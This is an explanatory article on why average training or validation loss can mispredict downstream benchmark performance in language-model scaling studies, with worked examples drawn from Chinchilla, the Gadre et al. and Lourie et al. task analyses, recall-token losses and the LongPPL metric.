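# Why average training or validation loss can mispredict task performance in scaling studies of language models

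## What does loss measure, and why do scaling studies rely on it?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next. During pretraining, the first phase of its development, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to give higher probability to the tokens that actually follow in a large corpus. The algorithm does this by reducing a quantity called the loss.

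Developers can rarely afford to train a large model twice, so they run scaling studies. They train a series of much smaller models, measure by average loss how well each one predicts text, fit a curve to the results and use the curve to plan the large model. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that, when parameters and data grow together, a single run at one billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at four million. But developers ultimately want good performance on downstream tasks, such as answering questions or writing code, and average loss tracks that performance closely in some circumstances and poorly in others. Much of the mismatch comes from how the two are measured.

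### From probabilities to loss

Suppose a weak model is given "The capital of France", and the text continues with three tokens: "is", "Paris" and a full stop. The model assigns these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 as it reaches each one. The negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.693, 1.609 and 2.303. Their average, 1.535, is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 4.64, which corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 4.64 equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Doubling the probability of any one token lowers the average loss by the same 0.231 nats, whether that token is "Paris" or the full stop.

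Training loss is this average over the text the model learns from, and validation loss is the average over text the developers held back. The gap between them grows when a model sees the same text repeatedly and begins to memorise it. With only one pass through the data, the gap is small enough that *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) treats the smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text.

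Either way, the loss is usually an average over very different kinds of writing. For example, *Byte Language Models* (2026) describes the small validation set for OLMo 3, an openly released model family, as 18,523 documents drawn from web crawls, books, Reddit, Wikipedia, scientific papers and code. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) describes such an aggregate loss as in effect a weighted combination of everything the model should learn. Each thing's weight depends on how often it occurs. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models fit text from many sources, notes that frequent strings can dominate the average and hide subtler differences on other strings.

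Losses per token are comparable only between models that cut text into tokens in the same way. The program that does the cutting, the tokenizer, may produce many short tokens or fewer long ones, and a long token is harder to predict. The usual remedy is to convert to bits per byte:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × loss in nats ÷ ln 2

A text has the same number of bytes regardless of the model. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a widely used training corpus, gives a figure of 0.29335 tokens per byte for the tokenizer of the early model GPT-2. At that rate, a loss of 2.5 nats per token equals 1.06 bits per byte. A second model whose tokenizer needs only 0.22 tokens per byte would encode the text equally well, at 1.06 bits per byte, if its loss were 3.33 nats per token, which is a third higher.

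Bits per byte still depends partly on the tokenizer, although many papers assume it does not. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, calculated bits per byte for untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. A larger vocabulary raises the loss per token and lowers the number of tokens per byte, but these effects do not cancel. On English web text, the score was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, so some untrained models scored better than others only because of their vocabulary size. A study that uses one tokenizer throughout avoids this problem.

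### The scaling law

Loss became the standard yardstick because it turned out to be so regular. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers (the network design behind most language models) with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and compute. Doubling the parameter count, with ample data, multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained more than 400 models and proposed the formula that Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, still call arguably the most popular:

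L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set the size of these terms, while the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from fitting the curve to finished runs.

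E is the irreducible loss, and everything above it is reducible. Some loss is irreducible because text is partly unpredictable. If ten continuations of a sentence are equally likely, even a perfect predictor has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, at that point. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) splits loss the same way, into the entropy of the text and the model's excess entropy, and notes that nobody can tell from a model's loss on a given word how much comes from each. Researchers can therefore only estimate E, by extrapolating the fitted curve to unlimited parameters and data.

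Training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), depends on both N and D. Processing one token takes about 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about another 4N. The total is about 6N per token, or roughly 6ND for a run of D tokens. When Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in detail for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, this approximation was within about 10% of their count.

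With compute fixed, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Plotting loss against parameter count therefore gives a U-shaped curve, called an IsoFLOP curve, because models on the left are too small and models on the right have trained on too little text. The lowest point is the compute-optimal size. Hoffmann and colleagues drew these curves for nine budgets between 6×10^18 and 3×10^21 FLOP, fitted a parabola to each, and found that the best parameter count grew roughly as the square root of compute, an exponent of about 0.5. This means parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier estimated an exponent of 0.73, which led developers to build much larger models and train them on relatively little data.

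DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla's design was chosen based on loss, but it also improved task performance: Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam-style multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%.

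The difference in loss between Chinchilla and Gopher was small. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the published fit by reconstructing 240 of the original data points from a published figure and refitting the formula. They got different constants, and the original team later confirmed that the optimiser used for its fit had stopped too early. The new values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. For the two models' sizes, the refitted formula gives a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. Chinchilla's loss was therefore less than 0.03 nats lower, yet it scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU (the models also differed in a few training details, such as the optimiser). More than nine tenths of each loss is the irreducible term E, so the two losses differ only in the small remainder.

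After the refit, the formula also agreed with the IsoFLOP results, at about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas the constants published in 2022 had implied about 70. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later re-extracted the data from the same figure and again put the exponent for model size near 0.50, with a confidence interval more than forty times wider than the original. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. Developers now train small models on far more data than that because small models are cheaper to run.

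### How benchmarks produce a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. Much of the scaling literature uses multiple-choice questions, which can be scored without the model writing anything. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure. The evaluator computes the log probability of each candidate answer given the question, and counts the item as correct if the right answer has the highest. Longer answers tend to have lower log probabilities because they contain more tokens, so evaluators often divide by length.

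The candidates can be option letters or full answers. One question in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, is which piece of safety equipment keeps mold spores out of the respiratory system. Under option-letter scoring, the prompt lists four labelled options and the evaluator compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". Under answer-text scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of "breathing mask", "safety goggles" and the other full answers. On the harder ARC-Challenge set, where guessing gives about 25%, Biderman and colleagues measured the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX at 38.0% with answer text and 26.6% with letters.

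Generative benchmarks require the model to write out a response. For a mathematics problem, the evaluator may extract the final answer and check it for an exact match with the reference. For a programming problem, the evaluator runs the code against a set of tests. Since sampling involves chance, researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The standard estimator, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), takes n samples of which c are correct and computes

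pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. With 10 samples and 2 correct, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The more obvious calculation, 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, gives 0.67, and the same paper shows that this shortcut underestimates consistently.

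Most models that the public uses have gone through post-training. This is further training by fine-tuning on examples of good responses or by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. Scaling laws describe a model's loss before post-training, while published benchmark scores often come from the model after it.

### Why loss is attractive

Loss takes very little compute to measure. A single pass through the network gives the probability of every token in a passage, as Biderman and colleagues explain, whereas a generative benchmark requires sampling whole answers many times. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) cut two mathematics benchmarks from 8,500 and 12,500 problems to 128 each to keep the computation manageable.

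Loss is also smooth. Even a small rise in the probability of the correct token lowers it, while multiple-choice accuracy changes only when the right option overtakes the strongest wrong one. A validation set also contains many tokens, which reduces noise in the average. Roberts and colleagues found that a scaling law in parameters and tokens fit their downstream evaluations poorly, which they attributed to noise and the small size of the datasets.

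For small models, loss may be the only usable measure. GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) scored 24.5% on MMLU with option letters, which is chance level. When small models score at chance, a benchmark can't separate the good ones from the bad, but their losses still differ. Lourie and colleagues recovered a scaling law from models of only 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on one of 268 million. However, they needed 256 training configurations (learning rates and similar settings) at each size to get an accurate law, and found no visible law with 4 or 16.

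### Three jobs for one number

Scaling studies use loss to forecast task scores, rank candidate designs and find optima such as the best model size. These uses have different requirements, so loss can work well for one and badly for another.

To forecast a benchmark score, a developer extrapolates to get a value for a large model's loss and then converts that value into a score (a two-stage prediction), so errors in either step affect the result. The extrapolation alone can produce large errors. For four published sets of runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for other curves that fitted the data at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. When extrapolated far beyond the data, these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a target loss.

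Ranking is less demanding than forecasting, because only the order has to be right. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on text from other sources differed from loss on the training distribution by a roughly constant offset. Not knowing that offset would make a forecast wrong but wouldn't change a ranking. Lourie and colleagues used loss to compare two places for the normalization layers in a transformer, which keep the network's internal values in a stable range. Placing them before each block was better at every size in the range they explored. When they extrapolated to much larger models, the other placement eventually became better if each design was assumed to have its own irreducible loss, but not if the two were assumed to share one. They trust the comparison near the data but not the extrapolation, and they use loss as a stand-in for capability only while the training data stay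 the same.

Loss can identify the best setting for a task only if loss and task performance reach their best values at the same point. Agreement across models of very different sizes is weak evidence for this, since nearly every measure improves with scale. Schaeffer and Koyejo give an example, though it compares two kinds of loss rather than a loss with a task. They reanalysed 56 runs from a 2024 study by Tao and colleagues on the best vocabulary size, comparing bits per character (a close relative of bits per byte) with a loss adjusted for how common each token is. Across models from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters, the two measures correlated at 0.989, but the correlation fell to 0.057 once differences between model sizes were removed. Bits per character was lowest at the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 tokens, for every model size, while the adjusted loss was lowest between 10,240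 and 48,128 tokens.

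## How often does task performance follow loss?

Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and a higher MMLU score, but that is one pair of models and one benchmark. Measuring how often loss and task performance improve together requires many models, each with a measured loss and scores on many tasks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) built such a collection in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*. Researchers have since used it to argue both for and against relying on loss.

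### Predicting an average score

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 transformers, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three corpora: C4 and RefinedWeb, which consist of filtered web pages, and RedPajama, which mixes web text with other sources. They used between 5 and 640 training tokens per parameter, because developers often train small models far beyond the compute-optimal ratio of about 20. For each model, they measured loss on held-out C4 text and the error rate (the share of questions answered wrongly) on 46 tasks.

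Their forecast has two steps. The first predicts loss from the training compute, C, and the number of tokens per parameter, M. They took the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, assumed that its exponents for parameters and data are equal, and substituted N = √(C/6M) and D = √(CM/6). This gives

L(C, M) = E + (p × M^h + q × M^−h) / C^h

where p, q and h are fitted constants. Training on more tokens per parameter changes the bracket but not the exponent h, so reducible loss falls with compute at the same rate for every ratio. The second step converts loss into an average error rate:

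Err(L) = c − k × exp(−g × L)

Here c, k and g are fitted, and c is the error rate that the formula approaches when loss is very high. For models trained on RedPajama, the 2024 preprint of the same paper gives c = 0.857, k = 2.21 and g = 0.715. With these values, the formula gives an average error of 67.6% at a loss of 3.5, 59.8% at 3.0 and 48.7% at 2.5. The same reduction in loss therefore lowers the error more when loss is already low.

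The largest RedPajama model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 138 billion tokens, using about 5.7×10^21 FLOP. Putting the published constants into the two formulas gives a loss of about 2.46 and an average error of about 48%. Gadre and colleagues had fitted the second formula to six smaller models that together used about a twentieth of that compute. Their prediction of the average error had a relative error of 0.05%. (Predicting 55% when the true figure is 50% would be a relative error of 10%.) For a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, the relative error was 3.6%. They predicted loss to within 0.7% for both models using even less compute, roughly 1/300 of what the models took. Their ranking of the nine largest models by predicted error had a correlation of 0.88 with the true ranking.

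The team averaged over tasks because single tasks were much harder to predict. The table gives the relative errors of their predictions for the three 6.9-billion-parameter models. In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage. OpenBookQA consists of elementary science questions, and in HellaSwag a model picks the sentence that best continues a description.

| Task | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
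|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.6% | 25.7% | 82.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 29.0% | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 16.8% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| LAMBADA | 15.0% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |

The single-task forecasts were also unstable. Each fit estimated three constants from only six models, so one model could change the result greatly. Leaving out the largest model cut the error for ARC-Easy on C4 from 29% to 1% but raised the error for OpenBookQA from 17% to 96%. It also raised the error for the average on RedPajama from 0.05% to 10.64%. The 0.05% is therefore partly luck, and errors of a few per cent better indicate how well the method works.

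The average covers 17 of the 46 tasks. Gadre and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of their 154-million-parameter models beat chance by 10 percentage points, to measure signal rather than noise. The choice made little difference to the result. With all 46 tasks, the relative error stayed below 3%, and it remained fairly stable even when they kept only the six tasks with the strongest signal.

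Other researchers had found similar regularities, which Lourie, Hu and Cho review before challenging them in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). Huang and colleagues (*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, 2024) found that task performance is roughly linear in loss, and used loss to compare models that differed in training recipe as well as size. Du and colleagues (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024) found that models with equal pretraining loss tend to perform alike, regardless of their size or amount of training data. But they also found abilities that appeared only once loss had fallen below a threshold, which is a departure from a smooth curve.

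### Forty-six tasks, one at a time

Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalyzed the 46 tasks in the results published by Gadre's team. They plotted each task's performance against validation loss, fitted Gadre's formula to it and sorted the plots by shape. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On these tasks, performance rose as loss fell, with little variation around the trend, and the relation was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Researchers who have measured only small models can extend such a line to larger ones.

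They sorted the other 28 tasks into five patterns:

- Inverse: performance gets worse as loss improves.
- Nonmonotonic: performance switches between rising and falling. CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, behaved this way.
- Noisy: performance rises overall, but individual models lie far above or below the trend. Some scatter is unavoidable in a small test such as Novel Concepts, part of the BIG-bench collection, whose 32 questions are worth about three percentage points each.
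- Trendless: performance is flat, or too scattered to show a direction. In Gadre's data, scores on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, hovered around chance.
- Breakthrough: performance is flat, rises abruptly and then levels off. Gadre and colleagues saw a step of this kind on CS Algorithms, another BIG-bench task.

On a noisy task, a forecaster gets the direction right, and more measurements may help. On a breakthrough task, a forecaster can't tell from small models on the flat stretch when performance will rise or how high it will go. Lourie, Hu and Cho call such a change a structural break, meaning that the function describing one part of the curve doesn't describe another. A more flexible formula can fit a break that is in the data, but it can't locate one beyond the largest model measured.

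The tasks included widely used benchmarks such as BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and HellaSwag, and the training and validation corpora were also standard. The paper also shows that changing the validation corpus can reverse which training corpus looks better for a task, but most of the 46 tasks were irregular even when the training and validation data were held fixed.

### The same tasks in a second study

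If each task had a characteristic curve, a developer could look up which benchmarks are predictable and use only those. To test whether tasks have such curves, Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre's results with those of *DataDecide*, a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues on choosing training data with small experiments. The two studies shared ten tasks. *DataDecide* had not used C4 for validation, so Lourie, Hu and Cho computed C4 loss for 200 of its saved models: five sizes from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, five training corpora and eight points during training.

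The comparison highlights three tasks whose trends differed between Gadre's study and *DataDecide*, including MMLU and CommonsenseQA. On MMLU, performance improved as loss fell in both studies, but the shape of the trend and the amount of scatter were very different. On CommonsenseQA, the trend was nonmonotonic in Gadre's results but followed a clean, predictable curve in *DataDecide*'s. The studies used different model architectures, prompts and answer formats, and Gadre's version of CommonsenseQA offered fewer answer options. Any of these differences might be responsible, since the comparison did not vary them one at a time.

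BoolQ showed no trend in *DataDecide* because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. A trend emerged with Gadre's models, which covered a wider range. Under Gadre's formula for the RedPajama average, the predicted error changes by only four percentage points between losses of 3.0 and 2.8, which ordinary variation between models can hide, but by 19 points between 3.5 and 2.5. A flat plot can therefore mean that task performance doesn't depend on loss, or just that the models' losses were too similar.

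One of the ten tasks, a test of social reasoning called SIQA, had incorrect answers in the evaluation software that Gadre's team used. The software's developers corrected them only in a later version, so Lourie, Hu and Cho left SIQA out of their comparison. SIQA is on Gadre's list of 46, but removing it would change the 39% by little more than a point in either direction. The error still shows that an odd scaling curve can come from a faulty benchmark rather than from the models.

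### Why the average is smoother than the tasks

The two papers use the same models but measure different things. Gadre and colleagues showed that the average over many tasks follows loss. They said that predictions for individual tasks were much noisier, and left accurate ones to future work. Lourie, Hu and Cho showed how irregular most of those individual tasks are. Both results can hold because averaging removes irregularities in two ways.

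Averaging scores across tasks cancels noise. If scores on each of 17 tasks scatter around their trend by 5 percentage points, and the deviations are independent, the average scatters by 5/√17, or about 1.2 points. In practice less of the noise cancels, because the same models are tested on every task, and a model that is unusually good for its loss may do well on many of them.

Averaging across tasks also smooths out jumps in individual tasks. For example, 20 tasks might each stay flat until loss falls to some threshold and then improve by 40 points at once. If the thresholds are evenly spaced between losses of 3.5 and 2.5, the average rises by 2 points for every 0.05 nats, which is almost a straight line. A forecaster could extend that line successfully without being able to predict any of the 20 tasks. The trend also stays smooth if some tasks remain at chance, since they only add a constant,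 or if there are a few inverse tasks, which only make the line less steep.

A predictable average helps developers judge whether a larger model will be better overall, but is much less useful for judging whether it will write working code or answer medical questions. The average can change smoothly while one skill suddenly improves and another gets worse, and developers can't tell from a forecast of the average which skills those will be.

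### What the 39% depends on

The figure comes from one set of models, one set of tasks and one way of sorting plots, so it shouldn't be read as the probability that any given task will scale predictably.

The models were small. Only nine of the 104 had 1.4 billion parameters or more, and the other 95 had at most 411 million. Many of the tasks were too hard for models of that size. On 29 of the 46, a 154-million-parameter model did not beat chance by the 10 points Gadre required, and MMLU scores were close to chance. Such a task can look trendless just because no model has reached the point where performance starts to improve. Inverse scaling may also be temporary. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that performance on some tasks gets worse before it recovers. Larger models would probably move some tasks out of the trendless and inverse groups, but they could also reveal plateaus or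 jumps in tasks that look predictable so far. The share of predictable tasks may therefore rise less than the near-chance scores suggest.

Weak scores are also only part of the explanation, because beating chance in a small model is neither necessary nor sufficient for a predictable curve. CommonsenseQA met Gadre's requirement and was still nonmonotonic. At most 16 of the 17 tasks that met the requirement can therefore be among the 18 predictable ones, so at least two predictable tasks did not meet it.

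The percentage could also easily change with a different list of tasks, such as one with more large, well-tested benchmarks or fewer variants of the same one. Fifteen of the 46 tasks have fewer than 300 questions, so part of their scatter is sampling noise. Some are near duplicates. HellaSwag and MMLU each appear twice, with and without worked examples in the prompt, and a simple arithmetic test appears with and without spaces. Fifteen tasks come from BIG-bench. Even if the 46 were a random sample of independent tasks, which they are not, a 95% confidence interval around 39% would run from about 26% to 54%.

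Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the tasks by eye. They report how closely Gadre's formula fits each task, but they didn't use a numerical cut-off because they wanted conclusions that did not depend on one particular formula. They accept that researchers might disagree about individual plots, but reply that researchers might equally disagree about a formal rule. The boundary between "predictable" and "noisy" is the most open to dispute, since both labels describe a rising trend and differ only in how much scatter is too much. Each task counts for 2.2 percentage points, so moving five borderline tasks from "noisy" to "predictable" would raise the predictable share to half. A blog post written in reply, *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, focuses on testing how reliable the sorting is, using one human rule and three prompts for an AI model.

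Even if performance followed loss on 60% of tasks, a developer would still have to check each task before relying on a forecast, which is the paper's practical advice. The counterexamples matter more than the exact percentage, and CommonsenseQA is a strong one because its pattern changed between two careful studies.

Lourie, Hu and Cho state two further limits. All their data come from two existing projects, and they may have missed biases that the projects share. They also claim only that these scaling laws are unreliable under current practice. They point out that training neural networks was once notoriously difficult and later became routine, and that better measurement and estimation might make forecasting task performance routine too.

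### Later responses

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dispute the view that task performance is unpredictable. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, using two data mixtures, and predicted accuracy directly from the training budget, without using loss. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks, and it extrapolated better than predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss.

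This result is evidence against treating 39% as a general rate, though it doesn't contradict the earlier count. The models were larger, and choosing popular benchmarks favours tasks with a clear signal. The result also doesn't show that loss is a poor guide to those tasks. When the data mixture and tokens per parameter stay fixed, loss falls smoothly with compute, so a score that is smooth in compute should also be smooth in loss. The advantage of the direct method is that it requires estimating only one curve instead of two.

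*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, from January 2026, cites the 2025 count as evidence that reliable prediction remains a challenge. It drops the assumption that performance follows a fixed formula and gives the predictor richer information than compute or loss alone.

In October 2026, Lourie and colleagues returned to the question in *Small-Scale Experiments* and offered a partial explanation for the mixed record. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. In a random search, only 7.9% of configurations at 4 million parameters came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They argue that this sensitivity also makes task performance harder to forecast, and that later training stages and the many different evaluations add further difficulties. Gadre's team tuned its models at 20 tokens per parameter and used the same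 settings at every other ratio, so some of its models may have been further from their best than others.

Better tuning would probably improve predictions of loss from compute more than predictions of task performance from loss. Poor tuning raises a model's loss, but if its task scores drop accordingly, the model stays on the same curve of performance against loss. Lourie and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the settings and compared two architectures on the same training data. All the models followed a common trend on ARC-Easy and several other tasks chosen because small models already show signal on them. Poor tuning is therefore unlikely to explain most of the jumps and reversals in the 2025 count, which appeared in plots against loss.

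## How does averaging over a mixed corpus hide changes in one skill?

Jumps and reversals in plots against loss are less surprising once the aggregate is taken apart. If a share w_i of the validation tokens comes from source i, and the model's loss on that source is L_i, then

L = w_1 × L_1 + w_2 × L_2 + … + w_n × L_n

A source with few tokens therefore has little influence on the total, however much the developers care about the skill it exercises.

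Suppose a corpus is 95% web text and 5% mathematics. Model A has a loss of 2.60 on the web text and 1.60 on the mathematics, while model B has 2.58 and 1.80.

Model A: 0.95 × 2.60 + 0.05 × 1.60 = 2.550

Model B: 0.95 × 2.58 + 0.05 × 1.80 = 2.541

Model B has the lower average loss but is much worse at mathematics. Its loss there is 0.20 nats per token higher than model A's, which adds up to 20 nats over a typical 100-token solution, so model A gives the whole solution a probability nearly 500 million times higher.

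To see when this happens in general, let w be the share of tokens that exercise the skill, d the amount by which B's loss is higher on those tokens, and g the amount by which B's loss is lower on the rest. B has the lower aggregate loss whenever

d/g < (1 − w)/w

If mathematics makes up 5% of the tokens, B has the lower average loss as long as its disadvantage in mathematics is less than 19 times its advantage on the rest of the corpus. In the example it is 10 times as large, and B would still have the lower average if its mathematics loss were 0.37 higher than A's. With a 1% share, the limit is 99 times. Changing the mix of the corpus can also reverse the ranking of the same two models. If mathematics made up 10% of the tokens, A's average loss would be 2.500 and B's would be 2.502.

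A reversal can happen only if each model is better on one of the sources, because if B were better on both, every weighting would favour B. Even without a reversal, the average can make a large change look trivial. An improvement of 0.20 nats in mathematics alone would lower the aggregate loss by just 0.01.

### Most tokens say little about a given skill

Reporting a separate loss for each source only partly solves the problem, because the tokens within a single document also differ. Many are easy to predict, such as the second half of a long word, and others are nearly unpredictable, such as the name of a character who has just entered a story. Any competent model does well on the easy tokens and badly on the unpredictable ones, so a particular skill may affect only the small share of tokens that remains. The formula above still applies, with kinds of token in place of sources.

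In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) measured this effect for recall, the ability to reuse something mentioned earlier in the same text. They pretrained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile. Some used attention, which gives a transformer direct access to any earlier token. Others used gated convolutions, which need less compute and combine earlier tokens through fixed filters.

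If a passage mentions Tim Rice and later repeats "Tim", a model can predict "Rice" by recall. Zoology (Arora et al., 2023) counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the passage. It excluded pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, because a model can memorise common pairs like "of the". Only 6.4% of tokens qualified, but they accounted for 82% of the average gap between the gated convolution models and attention models.

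The table gives losses in nats per token for some of the models. RWKV is one of the designs without attention.

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 125 million parameters | 2.40 | 0.77 | 2.52 |
| Attention, 360 million | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.36 |
| RWKV, 169 million | 2.45 | 1.74 | 2.51 |
| RWKV, 351 million | 2.28 | 1.34 | 2.35 |

At about 350 million parameters, RWKV's aggregate loss is only 0.03 nats worse than the transformer's, but its recall loss is 0.65 nats worse. The table also shows a real reversal, in which the larger RWKV model's loss is 0.12 nats lower than the smaller transformer's on all tokens but 0.57 nats higher on recall tokens.

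Repeated pairs are a crude sign of recall, since a model may also need to recall a paraphrase or an idea. But an experiment supported the team's diagnosis. They added input-dependent operations, such as attention, to a convolutional model, only at the repeated pairs and in fewer than 10% of its layers. The modified model outperformed the transformer baseline on the Pile.

The weakness also shows up in task scores. In a follow-up paper, *Simple Linear Attention Language Models Balance the Recall-Throughput Tradeoff*, Arora et al. (2024) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with a new architecture called Based. It matched Mamba, a leading alternative to attention, in perplexity but scored 10.36 percentage points higher on tasks that rely heavily on recall.

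In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) found the same pattern in newer architectures. They compared three one-billion-parameter models with matched training data and budgets: a transformer, a purely recurrent network (which compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size) and a hybrid of the two. Late in training, the transformer and the recurrent network had roughly equal aggregate loss. But on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, the recurrent network's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher than that of the other two models. It offset this with a lower loss than the transformer on nouns, verbs and similar words that did not continue a repeated sequence.

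The same word filter roughly doubled the largest loss gap between the transformer and the hybrid, from 0.06 to 0.12 nats. Filtered losses require almost no extra computation, because an ordinary validation run already produces a loss for every token. Li and Merrill present the filters as a proof of concept, and this comparison uses losses rather than benchmark scores.

### Tokens that depend on distant text

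Developers of models that can read very long inputs have often cited low perplexity as evidence that the models use all of the text. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found almost no relation between perplexity and scores on long-context benchmarks, and attributed this to averaging.

The first experiment used LongEval, a test in which a model must find a number on a particular line of a long document. Most words of the answer restate the question, and the model needs the document only for the number. Across prompts of different lengths, perplexity on the number closely tracked accuracy for the two models tested, while perplexity on the other words barely did.

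Ordinary text has no marked answers, so the team used a strong evaluator model to find tokens that play a similar role. The evaluator predicts each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only the last K tokens. A token counts as a key token if

log P(token | all text) − log P(token | last K tokens) > 2

and

log P(token | all text) > −2

The first inequality requires the distant text to multiply the token's probability by more than 7.4. The second removes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full text, meaning their probability is still below about 0.135. The two rules together identified the answer tokens in LongEval with 98.2% accuracy. The team's metric, LongPPL, is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens alone.

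They computed it on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens, with K set to 4,096 and Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the evaluator. Fewer than 10% of tokens in such reports met even the first condition. The table shows how each metric correlated with benchmark scores across models. A perfect metric would have a correlation of −1, because lower perplexity should mean a higher benchmark score.

| Metric | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
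|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

Part of this contrast may come from the tokenizers. LongPPL keeps only key tokens that match across the evaluator's tokenizer and the tested model's, whereas ordinary perplexity per token is not comparable between tokenizers. A training experiment by Fang and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses one model, Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned it on the same books with either the ordinary loss or a version that gives more weight to tokens that benefit from distant text. After 200 steps, accuracy on LongEval was 24% with the ordinary loss and 46% with the reweighted one. The gain was much smaller in some other settings, such as two points when the training data were scientific papers.

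Distant text helps predict more than a few tokens, though. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the context made more than 40% of tokens easier to predict in almost all settings. Both findings can be true, because the 40% figure includes tiny improvements and LongPPL covers only tokens with large ones. Ordinary perplexity reflects the use of distant text, but it averages the few large gains with many small ones.

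A metric that concentrates on one kind of token, as LongPPL does, helps only if the task depends on that kind. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested LongPPL on different styles of step-by-step reasoning, where the texts are short. It predicted less well than ordinary perplexity, with rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

Sometimes the average hides a delay rather than a lasting weakness. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a transformer with six hybrids that replace half of its attention layers with cheaper ones. They fitted scaling laws to models with 15 to 65 million non-embedding parameters, checked them on models with 104 million and used them to predict results at 480 million. The seven validation loss curves nearly coincided, but the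 LongPPL curves started far apart and converged with more training.

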